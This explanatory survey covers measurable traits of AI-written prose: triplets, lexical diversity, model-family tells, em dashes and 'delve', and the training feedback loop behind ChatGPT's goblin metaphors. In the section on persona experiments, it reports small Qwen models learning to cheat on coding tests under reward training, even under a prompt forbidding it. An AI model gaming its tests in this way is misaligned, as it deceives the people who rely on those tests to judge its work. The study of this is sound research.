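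Banning particular words could leave an unnecessary contrast in place, because the model may express it with another phrase. When GPT-6 revised its own papers, it used "rather than" less often and "X, not Y" more often.

### Lists of three

Bakhshi counted lists of three in 225 argumentative texts, 75 each by experts, non-experts and a group of four models that included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models averaged 7.13 per text, the experts 3.73 and the non-experts 4.87. The machine texts had more sentences, but that explains little of the gap, since the averages per 100 sentences are about 6.8 for the models, 4.0 for the experts and 5.0 for the non-experts. The models used fewer rhetorical questions, with 2.28 per text compared with more than five per human text.

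A direct count supports the popular belief that AI prose is full of triplets, but a language model did the labelling and nobody formally checked its labels against human ones. The prompt also told the models to take a position and answer a counterargument, which may have affected how they wrote. The human texts came from magazines, blogs and similar outlets, so they didn't follow a common plan.

### What rhythm means in numbers

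The most obvious measure of rhythm is how much sentence length varies. Take two invented passages:

*Even:* The bakery opened early on Monday morning. The owner swept the floor beside the counter. Two children came in to buy rolls for breakfast. A delivery van stopped outside the front door.

*Uneven:* The bakery opened. The owner swept the floor beside the counter while two children, still in their school coats, argued about which rolls to buy. Nobody hurried. A delivery van stopped outside.

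Each passage has four sentences and 32 words, a mean of 8 words per sentence. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. The even passage has sentences of 7, 8, 9 and 8 words, so its standard deviation is √((1 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 4), or about 0.7 words. The uneven one has sentences of 3, 22, 2 and 5 words, so its standard deviation is √((25 + 196 + 36 + 9) / 4), or about 8.2 words. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the coefficient of variation, which is 0.09 for the first passage and 1.02 for the second. It can be used to compare texts whose average sentence lengths differ.

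The belief that AI sentences are unusually even in length has less support than the belief about triplets. *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026) applies the coefficient of variation to lines of verse, and describes models' lines as more uniform than those of human poets. But poets choose where to break a line, so this may not apply to sentences in prose. The paper cites two studies from 2024 for uniform sentence structure. One is the comparison of human journalism with articles by early Llama, Mistral and Falcon models, which are much older than today's chatbots.

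Surprise can also be spread evenly or unevenly across a text. Suppose four tokens in one text each have a surprise of 2 nats, while in another text three tokens have 0.1 nats and the fourth has 7.7. Both texts average 2 nats, so both have a perplexity of about 7.4, but the standard deviation is 0 in the first and about 3.3 in the second. Many systems discard unlikely tokens before sampling the next one, which is a reason to expect fewer peaks in AI text, at least as measured by the model that wrote it. None of the studies in this section measured surprise from token to token, so they don't show whether readers who call AI prose flat are responding to evenness of this kind.

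Bakhshi also measured how evenly rhetorical devices are spread through a text. On a scale where 1 means perfectly even, the machine essays averaged 0.75 and the experts' essays 0.67, so the experts bunched their devices together more. The score also tends to rise with the number of devices, since a text with very few can't spread them over many places.

### Varied words, repeated phrases

Lexical diversity is often measured as the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The dog chased the cat around the garden" has eight words, six of them different, so its ratio is 0.75. A related measure is the entropy of the word frequencies. It uses the same formula as the entropy of a model's prediction, but the probabilities are each word's share of the passage, so it doesn't measure how confident a model was. In the example, "the" has a share of 3/8 and the other five words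 have 1/8 each, which gives about 1.67 nats, compared with 2.08 if all eight words were different.

*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) measured 14 features in about 45,000 texts by people and eight open models. The texts came from Wikipedia, WikiHow, scientific abstracts, Reddit answers and Reddit stories. Lexical diversity and word-frequency entropy were the most dependable signs of AI. In machine text, average lexical diversity was about two standard deviations above the human average, and average entropy was about one above.

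A simple classifier using all 14 features was right 92% of the time. Its accuracy on individual models ranged from 79% for GPT-OSS 120B to 99% for Qwen 7B. On two newer commercial models, it was 82% for Gemini 3 Flash and 79% for GPT-5.4 mini. Lexical diversity was only the fourth most useful feature for GPT-5.4 mini. Average sentence length contributed very little. None of the 14 features measured how much sentence length varied, so this result doesn't settle the question about rhythm.

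Short texts tend to have higher lexical diversity because common words have less room to recur. Shan and colleagues therefore split the texts into four groups by length, and lexical diversity was the most useful feature in every group. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) also found a difference in lexical diversity, with models scoring 42.99 and people 38.49 on a version of the measure that averages over a moving window. In that comparison, people repeated words close together much more often.

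This seems to conflict with the common complaint that AI prose is repetitive. The explanation is probably that a model can avoid repeating itself within a passage and still use the same phrases in every passage. Massaro (2026), in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, compared 8 million words by various models with 8 million by people and counted sequences of one to four words. The table gives the number of different sequences divided by the total number:

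| Length of sequence | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 0.006 | 0.015 |
| 2 words | 0.165 | 0.255 |
| 3 words | 0.473 | 0.656 |
| 4 words | 0.688 | 0.887 |

Across millions of words, the models used fewer different words and phrases than the human writers did. "One of the most" appeared 2,787 times in the machine texts and 870 times in the human ones. Some of the repetition could come from the collection itself, if it contains many answers to similar prompts.

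Massaro also compared a memoir generated by ChatGPT in 2022 to an excerpt of similar length from *The Education of Henry Adams*. The ratio for four-word sequences was 0.756 in the memoir and 0.989 in Adams, who almost never repeated one. ChatGPT used "as an AI" 110 times in about 31,000 words. The comparison covers one old model and one unusually accomplished writer, so the contrast is probably greater than it would be for current models and ordinary prose.

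File compression also measures repetition, because compression programs save space by replacing repeated strings with short references. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) found that machine texts compressed more than human texts of similar length. The machine texts also became more compressible as they got longer, which human texts did not. Measurements therefore support the complaint about stock phrases, but the idea that chatbots have a poor vocabulary is wrong for single passages, at least by these measures.

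### What an AI editor leaves behind

The high diversity and entropy mostly disappear when a model edits a person's text. Shan and colleagues had three models revise 1,000 human texts using 31 prompts, from correcting grammar to adding detail. Across about 273,000 revisions, lexical diversity rose slightly (an effect size of 0.24) and entropy fell slightly (−0.28). GPT-OSS 120B raised entropy, while Llama and Qwen lowered it. Entropy also rose when the prompt asked for more detail and fell when it asked for a more concise text.

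The paper reports that the strongest effect of editing is a fall in lexical density, the share of content words such as nouns and verbs, with an effect size of −3.10. In the paper's own breakdowns, however, the effects range from −0.01 to 0.45 by type of edit and are positive in four of the five domains. An average of such values can't be near −3.10, so the direction of the change is uncertain.

The classification results don't depend on that figure. Given a random text from each group, a classifier using the 14 features ranked the two in the right order 98% of the time for edited and fully generated texts, but only 80% of the time for edited and human ones. By these measures, an edited text stays close to its human original. EditLens, a detector that uses the words themselves, reached 97% on edited and human texts, so editing leaves traces that the 14 features miss.

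Some of those traces are single words. "Notably" was 27 times as frequent in the edited texts as in the human ones, and "consequently" about 21 times. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, people who relied heavily on a model also argued differently, appealing to experts and statistics more often than people who wrote alone.

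## Ninety thousand articles: words and phrases that mark each model family

"Notably" and "consequently" are signs of AI editing in general. Other expressions point to one developer's models, and finding them takes a lot of text by several models on the same subjects. The marketing company Graphite published such a collection in September 2026. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) compares 10,000 human articles with 90,000 by nine GPT, Claude and Gemini models, each of which wrote about the same 10,000 topics. Graphite's October update to *AI Tells* (2026) added Claude Opus 5.5 and kept the 9,974 topics that the human writers and all ten models had covered.

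The human articles all date from before ChatGPT, so no chatbot can have influenced them. The models had to summarise and rewrite these articles, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (*Дослідники назвали нові слова й фрази, які можуть видавати текст, написаний ШІ*, 2026). Franzen (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* that every model received the same fixed prompt, which didn't ask it to imitate a person or avoid known tells. The results therefore describe how each model writes web articles by default.

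Graphite sells search-engine optimisation, which helps companies' pages rank well in search results. For that reason, Dellinger (2026), in *'This Matters'*, advises reading the study with some scepticism. But other researchers can check the counts, because Graphite lets anyone download the articles and the list of tells.

### How to count a tell

Graphite counts an expression as a tell if a model uses it at least twice as often per word as the human writers do. Suppose a phrase occurs 300 times in 9 million words by a model and 40 times in 6 million words by people. The rates are 33.3 and 6.7 per million words, so the model uses the phrase five times as often.

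An expression can be a word, a phrase of two or three words, or a *frame*, which is a pattern with a gap of up to three words. The frame "why … matters" covers "why timing matters" and "why the right insurance matters". Very rare expressions don't count, since one or two chance uses could double their rate. Graphite's interactive comparison, for example, includes a word or phrase only if it appears in at least 250 articles by one of the models or by the human writers. The minimum for frames is 120.

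Even so, the highest ratios are rough. Claude Opus 5.5 used "this matters" 116 times as often as people did. If it had used the phrase once in every article, a similar amount of human text would contain only about 86 uses. The real number is probably much smaller, so a few more human uses could lower the ratio considerably.

### Three families

Across the nine models, Druck found nearly 13,000 tells, of which 65% belonged to only one family. These were the habits of one model from each:

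| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured phrases | "rather than", "not simply" | "single most", "less like a … and more like" | "furthermore" |
| Overused type of expression | Corrections: 12 times the human rate | "Less X, more Y": 82 times | Intensifiers such as "absolutely" and "highly": 13 times |
| Mannered prose, relative to people | 1.2 times | About 2.5 times | About 2.5 times |
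| Em dashes | 88% below the human rate | Near the human rate | Far below the human rate |

"Mannered prose" is Anthropic's term for metaphor and flourish used in place of direct statements. Claude Opus 5 scored the articles on 1,000 of the topics for it, from 0 to 100, so this row is one model's judgement, while the other rows are based on counts.

Claude tends to use more superlatives than GPT, which uses more qualifications. Opus 5.5 used "the most powerful" 24 times as often as Astra, while Astra used "not necessarily" 17 times as often as Opus 5.5. InternetUA reports that Astra also used "may provide" and "can provide" more than 100 times as often as people did. Opus 5.5 often calls things important. Besides "this matters", it used "why … matters" 92 times as often as people did. It also often uses adjectives that praise a thing without describing it, such as "dependable" (23 times the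 human rate) and "thoughtful" (9 times).

The families may have more in common than the 65% suggests. Astra's "rather than" and Claude's "less like a … and more like" are different wordings of a similar contrast, but the study counts them as separate tells. The cut-off of two also creates differences, because a phrase that Claude uses at 2.1 times the human rate and GPT at 1.9 times would count as Claude's alone.

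### From one version to the next

Tells also change within a family. GPT-6 Astra had around 3,700, slightly more than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Of all the tells Druck found in either model, only 45% appeared in both. Because the two lists are about the same length, this means that roughly three in five of Astra's tells, or about 2,300, were already tells of Sol's. The rest were new or had just crossed the cut-off.

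Some of the changes are too large for the cut-off to explain. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. Between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, "can help you" became eight times as common and "is especially helpful" became 12 times as common, while Opus 5 used "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5. Training can also produce new habits that nobody planned, such as the repeated mentions of goblins in answers from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5.

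The number of tells in Claude's writing has fallen by about a third across the versions that Franzen lists, from 3,746 in Opus 4 to 3,059 in Opus 4.6, 2,666 in Opus 5 and 2,548 in Opus 5.5. Graphite also tracks 11 well-known features, such as formulaic endings and words that people already associate with AI. Their combined strength in distinguishing Claude from people fell by 53% between Opus 4 and Opus 5.5, so the well-known tells seem to be declining faster than the rest. Druck guesses that developers test for them and try to remove them, but the study presents no evidence about how the companies trained their models.

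### What happened to "delve"

Scientific papers provide a longer record of changing tells, and they show what people publish rather than what a model writes for an experiment. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, examined 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. They borrowed their method from studies of excess deaths during the COVID pandemic. For each word, they extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to 2024, which gave an expected share of abstracts, q. They then compared q with the actual share, p, in two ways:

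- The ratio p / q picks out rare words that have become much more common. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, and "underscores" in 13.8 times as many.
- The gap p − q picks out common words. "Potential" appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected.

By these measures, 454 words were unusually frequent in 2024, compared with 190 in 2021, at the height of the pandemic. Almost all the 2021 words related to the pandemic, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir", while almost all the 2024 words were style words, two-thirds of them verbs. Language models are the likely cause, since a new research topic would hardly make scientists in every field write "delves" and "showcasing".

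The gap also gives a minimum for the share of abstracts that models helped to write. If models caused the whole rise in "potential", that share was at least 5.2%. Counting several words together raises the minimum, because some abstracts contain one word and some another. A set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4%, and a separate set of 291 rarer words gave 13.6%. Kobak and colleagues put the minimum at 13.5%. The true share is probably higher, since a model can edit an abstract without using any of these words. But the method can't distinguish abstracts where a model wrote "delves" from those where a scientist picked up the word from reading AI prose.

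"Delve" has since declined. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, searched 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI for 80 terms. The table gives the share of articles containing four of them:

| Word | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| intricate | 1.6% | 6.2% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
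| underscores | 0.7% | 3.8% | 15.6% | 22.8% |
| robust | 16.0% | 19.3% | 28.6% | 41.8% |

Of the 80 terms, 30 became less common in 2025. In a larger set of papers, most of the new vocabulary lasted. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, tested 14,484 words in 2.5 million full papers. They found that 796 rose after 2022, 71 rose and then fell, and another 199 declined, including plain words such as "good" and "happen". The changes were largest in computer science and smallest in mathematics.

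Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the decline of "delve" both to newer models and to writers who have learned to avoid it. *Beyond Via* (2026) provides direct evidence for the first cause. It had models write abstracts and found that newer ones had stopped using "delve" and "intricate". The second cause is plausible because "delve" attracted much more public attention than "robust".

The models were poor at identifying the new vocabulary. When Thelwall and Kousha asked ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 for words associated with AI, the suggestions included "moreover", "furthermore", "thus" and "importantly". All four became less common in the MDPI articles between 2021 and 2025. "Furthermore" does distinguish Gemini's writing in Graphite's web articles, so that suggestion may have been right about Gemini but wrong about what researchers were publishing.

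### The em dash

The em dash is the long dash that sets off part of a sentence. Most keyboards have no key for it, so, as *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) points out, a person who uses one has often chosen it deliberately. For a model it is one more token. Many readers came to treat it as proof of AI writing, although it was never a habit of every family. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked 12 models for essays on ten everyday topics and compared some of their rates with those in eight published human essays:

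| Source | Em dashes per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 |
| Human essays, average | 3.23 |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.3 | 0 |

The human essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so at least one human author used the dash more than GPT-4.1 did.

Freeburg traces the em dash habit to markdown, a system of plain-text symbols for headings, lists and bold type that is common in training data. Markdown uses dashes to mark boundaries, and a model that learned this might do the same in ordinary prose. When Freeburg told the models not to use markdown, headings and bullet points almost disappeared, but GPT-4.1 still wrote 9.1 em dashes per 1,000 words. That fits the theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the model treats the em dash as ordinary punctuation. The base version of Llama 3.1 used only 0.49 per 1,000 words, well below the human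 average, so there is no sign of an inflated rate before post-training. Freeburg's claim that post-training determines how often a model uses em dashes is better supported, because the post-trained Llama used none.

Newer models have largely dropped the dash. GPT-6 Astra used it 88% less often than human writers did before ChatGPT and 95% less often than GPT-5, which used it about 2.4 times as often as those writers. Claude Opus 5 used 2.92 dashes per 1,000 words, close to the human rate, while Opus 5.5 used 0.015, or about one every 67,000 words. InternetUA cites a separate analysis by Arena.ai that put the drop in Opus 5.5 at 95%, compared with Graphite's 99%. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the company adjusted ChatGPT's use of the dash in response to what users wanted.

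An em dash in a text is now evidence that Opus 5.5 did not write it. Readers may be slow to notice this, especially as dashes have become more common online. Pew Research Center's *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked* shows a rise from 5.79 em dashes per 10,000 words of web text in early 2023 to 11.19 in early 2026, before Opus 5.5 and Astra came out. The later figure is still about a third of the average in Freeburg's essays, so whether a text has too many dashes depends on the human writing used for comparison. Franzen relays Druck's anecdote about a presenter who stopped to explain that a person had typed the em dash on a slide.

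### Closer to human word use, or further away

Graphite also compared each model's whole vocabulary with that of the human writers, using a measure called word-distribution divergence. It measures how far each word's share of the text differs between two collections, so lower values mean more similar word use.

By this measure, Claude moved closer to the human writers from Opus 4 to Opus 5, and closer again with Opus 5.5, whose divergence was 0.052 compared with 0.064 for Opus 5. GPT moved further away, from 0.101 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.109 for GPT-6 Astra, which was also further from human writing than the much older GPT-4.1. Astra's overall choice of words is less human than Sol's, even though it uses the famous tells 29% less often than people do.

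Opus 5.5 could reduce its divergence by 19% and still lose only 4% of its tells because divergence is measured on single words, and common words make up most of any text. "This matters" consists of two common words, so even heavy use of the phrase barely changes the divergence.

A lower divergence means that a model's vocabulary is closer to that of the web articles Graphite chose, not that its writing is better. Astra's vocabulary is less human than Opus 5.5's, but its style is less mannered. Opus 5.5's score for mannered prose fell from 16.75 to 10.57, still above Astra's 7.91 and the human writers' 6.65.

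### Why one phrase proves little

Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) notes that detection software sometimes misjudges a single document, while AI's favourite expressions show up clearly in very large collections. Bayes' rule explains why a tell works so much better on a collection. It starts from the odds that a model wrote a text before anyone looks at the wording, then multiplies them by how much likelier the wording is from a model than from a person:

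odds after = odds before × P(wording | AI) / P(wording | human)

The starting odds that AI wrote or edited a text depend on where the text comes from. Pew found signs of AI writing or editing on about 10% of the webpages it sampled in July 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's launch, the figure was 35%.

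Take 10,000 short passages, 10% of them by AI, and suppose that a certain phrase appears in 1% of the AI passages and 0.1% of the human ones. The phrase is ten times as common in AI text:

| | By AI | By people |
|---|---|---|
| All passages | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| With the phrase | 10 | 9 |
| Without the phrase | 990 | 8,991 |

Of the 19 passages with the phrase, AI wrote 10, so finding the phrase raises the probability that a model wrote the passage from 10% to about 53%. Not finding it barely changes the probability, because 99% of the AI passages don't contain it either. If AI had written 35% of the passages, finding the phrase would raise the probability to 84%.

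The much higher ratio of 116 compares people with only one model, so it can overstate how well the phrase identifies AI writing in general. Suppose Opus 5.5 wrote a tenth of the AI passages and the other models used "this matters" no more than people do. The phrase would then be about 12.5 times as common in AI passages as in human ones. If AI wrote 10% of all the passages, one containing the phrase would have a 58% chance of being AI-written. A tell specific to one family is therefore better evidence of which model wrote a text than of whether a model wrote it.

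In some settings, a single word can be strong evidence that a model was used. "Underscores" appeared in 0.8% of MDPI articles in 2021 and 22.8% in 2025. Thelwall and Kousha calculate that if models caused the entire rise, models account for the word in about 97% of the 2025 articles that contain it. The evidence is this strong because the word was very rare before ChatGPT and a large share of authors now use a model. But a chatbot may have polished only the sentence containing "underscores" in an article otherwise written by a person.

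### Why many tells are strong evidence

Now suppose someone checks a long article for 200 tells, each of which has a 5% chance of appearing if AI wrote it and a 1% chance if a person did. An AI article would contain ten of them on average, and a human article two. One tell on its own, with a ratio of 5, would raise the probability of AI from 10% to only 36%. If the article contains exactly ten, and the tells occur independently of each other, the ratios multiply:

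5¹⁰ × (0.95 / 0.99)¹⁹⁰ ≈ 3,900

The first part comes from the ten tells in the article, and the second from the 190 that are missing, since each absence counts slightly against AI authorship. Starting odds of 1 to 9 become about 430 to 1, a probability of 99.8%. For an article with only two of the tells, the probability would be less than 0.1%.

A short passage can't provide this much evidence. If the article has 1,000 words, a 50-word extract would contain on average 0.5 tells if a model wrote it and 0.1 if a person did. Most extracts of either kind would contain none.

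Real tells are also correlated. A writer who likes "this matters" probably also likes "matters most", so finding both provides less than twice as much evidence as finding one. In the extreme case where the 200 tells form 100 pairs that always appear together, the ten in the article count as only five. The combined ratio then falls from about 3,900 to 62, and the probability that AI wrote the article falls from 99.8% to 87%. Classifiers that name the model behind a text also combine many weak clues, so they have to allow for this overlap to state their confidence accurately.

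The human rates can change as well. Graphite measured them in articles from before ChatGPT, and people who now read AI prose every day may have begun to write "this matters" more often. If so, the phrase is weaker evidence about a new text than Graphite's ratio of 116 implies.

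## How training planted goblins in ChatGPT's prose

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) uses the company's own training records, which outsiders rarely see, to explain why its models kept mentioning goblins.

### The investigation

The models used goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors, the way a programmer might blame a bug on "a goblin in the login code". After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in tone, and OpenAI started checking its answers for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked OpenAI to include them in the check, which found that "goblin" had become 175% more frequent since the launch and "gremlin" 52%. Neither increase seemed alarming at the time.

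A few months later GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures far more often, and OpenAI compared the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose from, each of which has its own system prompt. In the prompt for "Nerdy", OpenAI described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports from OpenAI's chart that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky and 265% under Friendly, and fell under Efficient and Professional. A general fashion for goblins on the internet would probably have affected the personalities more evenly.

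The published parts of the Nerdy prompt call for playfulness but never mention goblins, so OpenAI examined the rewards it had used in training. It compared the model's training answers to the same task, with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy personality reward tended to be higher for answers containing either word. Because each comparison was within a task, differences between tasks can't explain the result. But answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, so the audit doesn't show that the words themselves raised the score.

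OpenAI applied this reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. But as goblins became more common in those answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the prompt. The absolute increases could still be very different. If mentions rose fivefold in both groups, from 1% to 5% of Nerdy answers and from 0.01% to 0.05% of the others (invented figures), most goblins would still be in Nerdy answers.

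### The feedback loop

OpenAI thinks the habit grew in a loop:

1. The Nerdy reward gives playful answers high scores.
2. Some of those answers happen to contain a goblin.
3. Training makes similar answers more likely, so the model's new samples contain more goblins.
4. Developers reuse some of the samples as example answers in later training.
5. The model learns the habit from the examples too, and mentions goblins even more often.

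OpenAI found direct evidence for the fourth step. The example answers for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. They also contained suspicious numbers of mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

An invented example shows how a slight preference can compound. Suppose 100 of a model's 100,000 answers mention a goblin. The developer uses a reward to choose answers for further training, and keeps 60% of those with a goblin and 50% of the rest. That leaves 60 goblin answers among 50,010, so a model that learns to write like the kept answers will mention goblins in 0.12% of its answers, up from 0.1%. Each round multiplies the odds of a goblin by 1.2:

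odds after n rounds = starting odds × 1.2ⁿ

| Rounds | Answers with a goblin |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 3.7% |
| 30 | 19% |
| 40 | 60% |

For the first ten rounds, hardly anyone would notice. If the developer then removed the preference after round 20, the share would stay at about 3.7%, because the model would keep learning from its own answers, including those with goblins. Real training is less tidy than this example, and OpenAI hasn't said how many such rounds its models went through.

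### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, so the habit no longer depended on the prompt.

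OpenAI resorted to an instruction for Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. Such an instruction can suppress the habit, but it doesn't change the model's training.

The habit was also easy to miss. *goblin mode 24 hours later* describes a search of about an hour for it in five GPT models. GPT-5.5 named a giraffe all ten times when asked for a creature beginning with G, and mentioned no goblins in ten answers about fantasy and adventure. The paper presents this as evidence against human feedback as the cause. But naming a creature is a different task from choosing a metaphor, and ten answers are too few to rule out an occasional habit. If 1% of answers mentioned a goblin, a sample of ten would contain none about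 90% of the time.

Retiring Nerdy was an intervention, and it shows that the prompt was leading GPT-5.4 to mention goblins. The evidence that the reward created the habit is correlational, though it comes from inside the training process and is consistent. OpenAI reports no direct test, which would involve training the same model twice, with and without the reward.

### Teaching small models to say "goblin"

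Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, did run training experiments. They took user questions from a public dataset, had a model answer them with a goblin in every reply, and trained small Qwen and Llama models on the results. In one experiment, some models saw the goblin answers with no system prompt, some under a persona prompt, and some first without a prompt and then under a persona. These are the shares of answers that mentioned goblins afterwards, averaged over three personas:

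| Training | Under that persona | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Persona only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No prompt, then persona | 72.8% | 68.0% |

When the models learned the habit only under a persona, it almost never appeared elsewhere. When the models had first been trained without a prompt, the same persona training raised mentions under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model has a default persona that influences all its others, so a habit spreads widely if training changes that default. Across four behaviours, habits stayed more confined when the model's internal state under the training prompt was further from its default state, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

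The 0.4% may be consistent with OpenAI's finding that goblins spread beyond Nerdy, because ordinary answers rarely mention goblins and even 0.4% could be a large relative increase. The training also differed, as these models copied example answers while ChatGPT's Nerdy training used rewards. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues used rewards to train Qwen on coding problems under a programmer prompt. Qwen learned to cheat on the tests in about 50% of its answers, and it also cheated in 42 to 55% under three other prompts, including one that told it not to cheat. So a behaviour rewarded under one prompt can spread almost completely to others, though cheating is not a habit of style, and a programmer is probably closer to the default persona than a nerdy mentor is.

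If OpenAI reused goblin answers without the Nerdy prompt attached, it was teaching the habit in the setting where the habit spreads most easily (first row of the table). OpenAI doesn't say whether the prompt was attached.

In the same experiments, Zhao and colleagues found a possible way to contain such habits. They trained the models to mention goblins under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", with a penalty for changing how they responded without a system prompt. The penalty reduced mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5% in Qwen and from 50.5% to 6.1% in Llama, and the models still used the word under the training prompt.

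### Do human raters cause word overuse?

OpenAI doesn't say whether human ratings contributed to the Nerdy reward, so the goblins are evidence about rewards in general. Many people blame the overuse of words such as "underscore" on the raters' taste. Juzek and Ward tested this explanation in two steps in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025).

Juzek and Ward first had the base and post-trained versions of a small Llama 3.2 continue 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in the base version to 51.4 in the post-trained one, and the verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. The post-trained model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and 813 of them were also more frequent than in the human continuations. Post-training therefore seems to explain both the overuse of these words and the gap in grammar. Juzek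 and Ward think the most likely cause is the stage where the model learns from preferences. The first stage, training on example answers, may also contribute, since the Mandarin "not X, but Y" was already more common after it in the open models that Peng and colleagues examined.

Juzek and Ward then ran an experiment on raters. They had Llama write hundreds of versions of each abstract and chose 30 pairs of similar length, where one version had many of the overused words and the other had few. They left out the most notorious words, such as "delve". They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. After excluding careless participants, they had 4,039 choices, 52.4% of which were for the version with more of the overused words.

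Juzek and Ward report this small preference as highly significant, but their main test treats every choice as independent, although each person could make as many as 20. Their second analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs, but it tests whether the share differs from zero when it should test whether it differs from 50%. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The share is 2.4 points above 50%, only 1.5 times the standard error, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

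The result for "nuanced" also fits the theory poorly. It had the largest increase of any word, yet raters chose the wordier version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest the word may have stood out too much.

The experiment makes human feedback a plausible cause of word overuse, but even a firm preference among the raters wouldn't have shown that it is the actual cause, because Juzek and Ward didn't train a model on the ratings. The two texts in each pair also differed in other ways, since Llama had written them separately.

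### Where the em dash came from

The main rival explanation is that models pick up these habits from pretraining text. Boggia suspects that advertising copy and motivational posts on the web contributed to the overuse of "not X, but Y", and that human feedback then strengthened it. Boggia also cites an earlier study by Juzek and Ward, which found no evidence that the raw training data caused the overuse of words such as "delve". It is less settled whether pretraining text explains the em dash habit.

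Goedecke, in *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?* (2025), attributes the habit to old books in the training data. Dashes in English print peaked around 1860, at roughly 30% above the modern rate. GPT-3.5 hardly used the em dash, while GPT-4o used it about ten times as often. Between the two, AI companies probably began scanning printed books for training data. Court filings show that Anthropic started in February 2024, and Goedecke assumes that OpenAI did something similar.

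However, even if all the training text had come from 1860 and the model had copied its punctuation exactly, the rate would have risen by only about a third. The actual increase was much larger, so something else must have multiplied the rate. Goedecke calls the theory largely speculation, and wonders why a model that learned its punctuation from old books doesn't sound more like *Moby-Dick*.

Goedecke also considered whether African raters might have favoured em dashes because the dashes are common in their own English. In a collection of Nigerian English, em dashes amounted to 0.022% of the word count, less than a tenth of the 0.25% or more reported for English in general. The raters' dialect is therefore an unlikely source of the models' em dashes, although raters can like a punctuation mark they seldom use.

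OpenAI's Sam Altman has given a simpler explanation. According to 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash*, he told a podcast host that his team added more em dashes because users liked them, and then said, "Now I think we have too many." His remark is the only direct testimony about the cause, but he gave no data and didn't describe the method.

*Em-ergence of the em-dash* examined 69,632 medical preprints and found that the share with an em dash in the discussion section stayed near 4% through 2023, then rose to 8.0% in 2024 and 20.3% in 2025. There was essentially no rise in acknowledgments and data statements, which authors have little reason to polish with a chatbot. The delay after ChatGPT's release fits Goedecke's point that the first ChatGPT model rarely used the dash, but it would also fit a slow uptake of chatbots among researchers. This correlation can't show which part of training led models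 to use the dash.

Freeburg, who traces the dash to markdown, changed only the prompt, not the training. When told not to use em dashes, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped completely, while GPT-4.1 still wrote 3.86 per 1,000 words, more than the average in the human essays. The habit is much harder to override in some models than in others. This difference doesn't show where the habit came from, and Freeburg acknowledges that the markdown theory is hard to disprove, because post-training could have strengthened the tendency in models with a high rate and weakened it in models with a low rate.

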